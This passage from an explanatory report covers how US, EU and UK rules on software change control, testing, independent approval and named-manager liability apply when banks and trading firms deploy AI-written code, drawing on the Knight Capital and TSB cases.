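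Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance instead sees the outages as a necessary phase. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as firms repair the underlying problems, and compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. If so, some outages are an unavoidable part of removing decades-old flaws, and a bank that avoided them by patching slowly would leave those flaws in place.

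A repair can be necessary and still cause an outage because it wasn't rehearsed. Opinions differ on how long the problem will last. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, expects more advanced models to keep finding new flaws, so that the repairs won't be "a one and done thing". That seems more likely than a single peak, at least while each generation of models is much better at hacking than the last and AI-written code keeps adding flaws. Microsoft's total fell from about 1,400 in October to more than 1,200 in November, but the two figures come from different counts, and two months are too few to show a peak.

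The disagreement affects what a bank should buy. Contractors make sense if the backlog will clear in a year. A permanent copy of the live system, with the short tests ready to run at any hour, costs more at the start but is useful even if the backlog doesn't clear, because the bank also needs it for every other AI-written change.

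## Who is answerable when an AI-written change fails

Some changes will fail even after thorough testing, and the bank's regulator will want to know who let them through. The main rules on software changes in the US, EU and UK apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. They put the duty on the firm and sometimes on named managers. A language model has no legal standing, so nobody can fine it or ban it from the industry.

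### US rules for trading systems

The market access rule that Knight Capital broke, Rule 15c3-5, is mostly about limits on orders. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires those limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can presumably buy the software for them but could not let a supplier's AI agent set the limits.

The rule does not mention software releases, but the SEC applied it to them in Knight's case, finding that the firm lacked controls "sufficient to ensure the orderly deployment of new code". The law firm WilmerHale's client note, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so the order was the best indication of what it covered. The SEC penalised Knight for missing controls, not for bad code. A broker with no limits would therefore breach the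 rule even if its code were perfect, but might not breach it by releasing faulty AI-written code if it had limits that stopped the release within seconds.

Each year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. Knight's certificate for 2012 stated only that the firm had processes in place to comply, and the SEC found it defective. A broker that makes 600 changes each working day will make about 150,000 a year. No chief executive can vouch for each of them, but the rule only requires the controls to be "reasonably designed". That is easier to certify if the limits are in a separate program that rarely changes. If a model also rewrites the limits, the certificate may be out of date within a week, so the firm should repeat the review after each such change.

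*Regulation SCI* (eCFR, 2014), an SEC regulation on the systems behind the securities markets, requires "Testing of all SCI systems and any changes to SCI systems prior to implementation", along with internal controls over changes. Firms must notify the SEC of serious faults immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours. They also report material changes every quarter, but each firm writes its own criteria for "material". An exchange that let a model make 5,000 small edits in a quarter might report none of them, even if together they replaced half of a program.

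The regulation covers exchanges, clearing agencies and large trading venues, but not ordinary brokers or banks. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. An order router like Knight's therefore still falls under the market access rule alone.

Regulation SCI also protects individual employees from liability for helping their firm break the rule on systems compliance, provided they reasonably carried out their duties under the firm's procedures and had no reasonable cause to think the procedures were failing. If an exchange's procedure requires a reviewer to read every altered line, an engineer who approves 300 lines in two minutes has not followed it and may lose the protection. If the procedure only requires the reviewer to click "approve", the engineer is probably protected, and the exchange has to defend the procedure.

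### EU rules for banks and trading firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to ensure that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". The firm's management body bears ultimate responsibility.

Technical standards from 2024 set out the detailed requirements. Firms must test systems before use and after maintenance, and the amount of testing depends on how critical the system is. They must carry out "source code reviews covering both static and dynamic testing", which means examining the code both without running it and while it runs. They must also have a way to abandon or reverse a failed change. Emergency changes can go in faster, but the firm must document and reassess them afterwards. This emergency rule covers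 most of the urgent patches that banks installed in 2026.

For separation of duties, the standards require "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. The purpose, which predates AI, is to make it harder for programmers to hide thefts or mistakes by having a second person approve their work.

Trading firms have further duties under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and its 2017 standards on algorithmic trading. A person designated by senior management must authorise any new trading algorithm or substantial update. Before release, the firm must limit the number of instruments traded, the size of orders, the positions held and the number of venues used. These limits resemble the staged release that would have contained Knight's fault. The firm also needs a kill function that can cancel all its open orders at once.

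The same standards require a record of each material change to trading software, showing when it happened, what it was, "the person that has made the change" and who approved it. If a model wrote the change, it is not obvious whom to name as the person who made it. The sensible choice is whoever instructed the model, with the model's name and version beside it.

### Personal liability in the UK

British rules put more weight on outcomes and named managers. Under the operational resilience rules, a bank identifies its important services, such as payments, and sets the maximum tolerable disruption to each. Since March 2025 it has had to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. These rules would clearly cover a repeat of TSB's outage. They have much less bearing on a translated program that credits customers a cent too little each night, because the service never stops.

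Britain's regime for senior managers could apply when an AI-written change fails. Since 2016, British banks have had to assign their main areas of business to named senior managers. If a bank breaks a rule in one of these areas, regulators can act against the manager responsible, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take".

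In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 migration, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly. TSB had not kept reassessing whether its supplier SABIS could do the work, and Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS and its subcontractors were ready.

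Abarca's fine was about a six-hundredth of what TSB paid its two regulators. He had not written the faulty settings, but he was answerable for accepting assurances. A manager who treats a clean report from an AI reviewer as proof that a change is ready is in a similar position, although SABIS had people who had done the work and could answer follow-up questions. If the bank's logs show that engineers approve most high-risk changes in two minutes, the manager will have to explain why nobody looked at the logs.

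### A fee change approved in two minutes

Suppose a bank in the EU wants to cut a fee from €15 to €10 for 3,000 named accounts. A language model writes 300 lines of code, a second model reviews them and finds no problems, and an engineer approves the change two minutes after opening it. At 400 lines an hour, the engineer had time to read about 13 lines.

Whether the bank meets the independence rule depends on who requested the code. If the engineer instructed the first model, the same person requested and approved the change, and the second model does not make that approval independent. If a product manager requested the change and someone in another team released it, the engineer is the independent approver, and the bank formally meets the requirement.

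The bank could also argue that a second model run by a separate quality team counts as an independent reviewer, because the EU standards refer to independent "functions" rather than people. Nothing in the wording clearly rules this out, and banks already let programs approve some routine changes. No regulator appears to have decided such a case. But the argument is weak for a change to a fee, because two models that work from the same ambiguous request can make the same mistake, and the standards also require effective quality assurance. It fails for trading algorithms, because a person must give the authorisation.

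The second model's report is more useful as part of the source code review, which the standards do not require a person to do. The standards also set no minimum time for approval. Two minutes could be enough if the engineer was checking a test report that showed exactly 3,000 fees had changed by €5, and someone from the product team had worked out the expected fees beforehand. The bank would then have good evidence that the change was right. If it had relied on the engineer reading the code instead, it would be in trouble, because its records would show that the review was too short for the engineer to have read the change.

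The table shows what the bank should be able to produce if the fee turns out to be wrong.

| Record | In this case | Do the EU standards require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and expected outcome | €15 to €10 for 3,000 named accounts | Yes |
| Test results | Old and new fees for every account | Yes |
| Way back | Switch off the rule and post refunds | Yes |
| Who requested and who approved | The product manager and the engineer | In effect, to show independence |
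| Models, versions and instructions | Both models, and the exact request each received | Not by name |
| What the approver looked at | Two minutes, with the files and reports opened | Not by name |

The last two entries take almost no effort to keep, since the software can store them automatically. Investigators would also need them to tell a misunderstood request from a badly written program. Without the instructions, the bank may be unable to work out why the code was written that way, because asking the model again may produce a different answer.

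US rules are less specific. Under the federal information security guidelines, banks are expected to consider "dual control procedures, segregation of duties" and similar measures, and to adopt them where appropriate. These guidelines protect customer information, so they apply to a fee program mainly because it reads customers' records. Examiners also assess how a bank manages changes. A US bank that let one engineer both request and approve the fee change would therefore be more likely to be criticized by an examiner than to break a specific rule.

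### Whether the AI supplier is a regulated third party

Under the EU act, the supplier of a coding model is probably a third-party provider of technology services, because it sells a digital service on an ongoing basis. If so, the bank must include certain terms in the contract, list it in a register, and plan for the service's failure if it supports a critical function. But firms that use such services "remain fully responsible for compliance with, and the discharge of, all obligations".

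The supplier comes under direct European oversight only if authorities designate it as critical. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business is AI models. A bank that buys a model through one of those cloud companies may therefore have a contract with a supervised firm while the model's maker is only a subcontractor. If the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, it may have no service provider to contact if the model fails.

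In the US, the Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies examine companies that perform services for banks, such as posting interest and charges to accounts. A coding model only writes the program that posts them, so it is unclear how far the act applies. Under federal guidance from 2023, the bank remains responsible for what its suppliers do.

Contracts rarely shift much of the cost either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece from 2026, reports that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. A trading firm that paid $2 million a year for a coding model and lost as much as Knight did would recover at most 0.4% of its loss. The piece also warns that since January insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. That probably matters less here, because such policies mainly cover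 injuries and damaged property. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, has the same limitation. It covers software, but customers cannot use it to recover an overcharged fee.

### What the US guidance on model risk leaves out

From 2011, American banks managed their credit and risk models under guidance known as SR 11-7, which the three federal bank regulators replaced on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

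The AI-written fee change falls outside the guidance for two reasons. The language model is generative AI, which the footnote excludes. The fee program is also not a "model", because the definition leaves out rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. This second exclusion would have made little difference under the old guidance, which was also about quantitative estimates. But if an AI wrote the code for a traditional credit-scoring model, the new guidance would still cover the scoring model, and the bank would still be expected to validate it.

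The guidance is also not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance does not cover. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said that a request for information on how banks use AI would follow.

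The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI, and focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems. It suggests basing the strictness of controls on the consequences of failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. The OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human had "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, a fuller record than many approval logs contain for code.

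According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. It also suggests that banks name accountable executives and an owner for each use, but it creates no new enforceable standards.

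One of the OCC's examples could mislead a bank that applies it to code. In its framework, the OCC says a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance". A coding model only produces text, like a drafting assistant, but once someone approves its code, that code can charge fees on every account overnight. Banks should classify a coding tool by the systems its code ends up in.

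### Whether the existing rules are enough

In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the government to clarify how the existing guidance on model risk and suppliers applied to AI. The revised guidance in April addressed only part of this request, because its principles apply to conventional AI models but not to the generative models that write code.

Several writers argue that existing duties still apply to AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still deal with the risks despite the lack of definitive guidance. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. In Britain, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA does not intend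 to write AI-specific rules and expects firms to rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime.

The opinion piece in American Banker accepts that the old guidance did not suit language models, but objects to removing it without a replacement. Its test for a bank is whether the bank can name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". The OCC's November framework, published after the piece, fills some of the gap with suggestions. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the authorities' approach "wait-and-see" in January 2026 and asked the FCA for guidance on how much assurance senior managers need when AI causes harm. Ropes & Gray reports that uncertainty over who is responsible had made some firms hold back from using third-party AI tools.

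The case for relying on existing rules is stronger for software changes than for a chatbot that advises customers. Banks should have to test a change, get independent approval for it and be able to reverse it, whether a person or a model wrote the code. New rules that applied only to AI-written changes would give staff a reason to hide their use of AI. The existing rules leave a few narrow questions open, such as whether a second model can be the independent approver and whether a bank must keep the instructions it gave the model that wrote the code. Regulators could settle these in a page of guidance.

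Clearer duties also need examiners who can enforce them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. She argues that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI. If examiners must wait until a weakness does serious damage, a habit of two-minute approvals could go unchallenged for years.

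*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the state regulators' umbrella group separately published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them too small for the April guidance to be very relevant. Small banks often buy their core banking systems from suppliers, so the most useful questions for an examiner to ask them may be whether the supplier uses AI to write changes and what the bank would see if a change went wrong.
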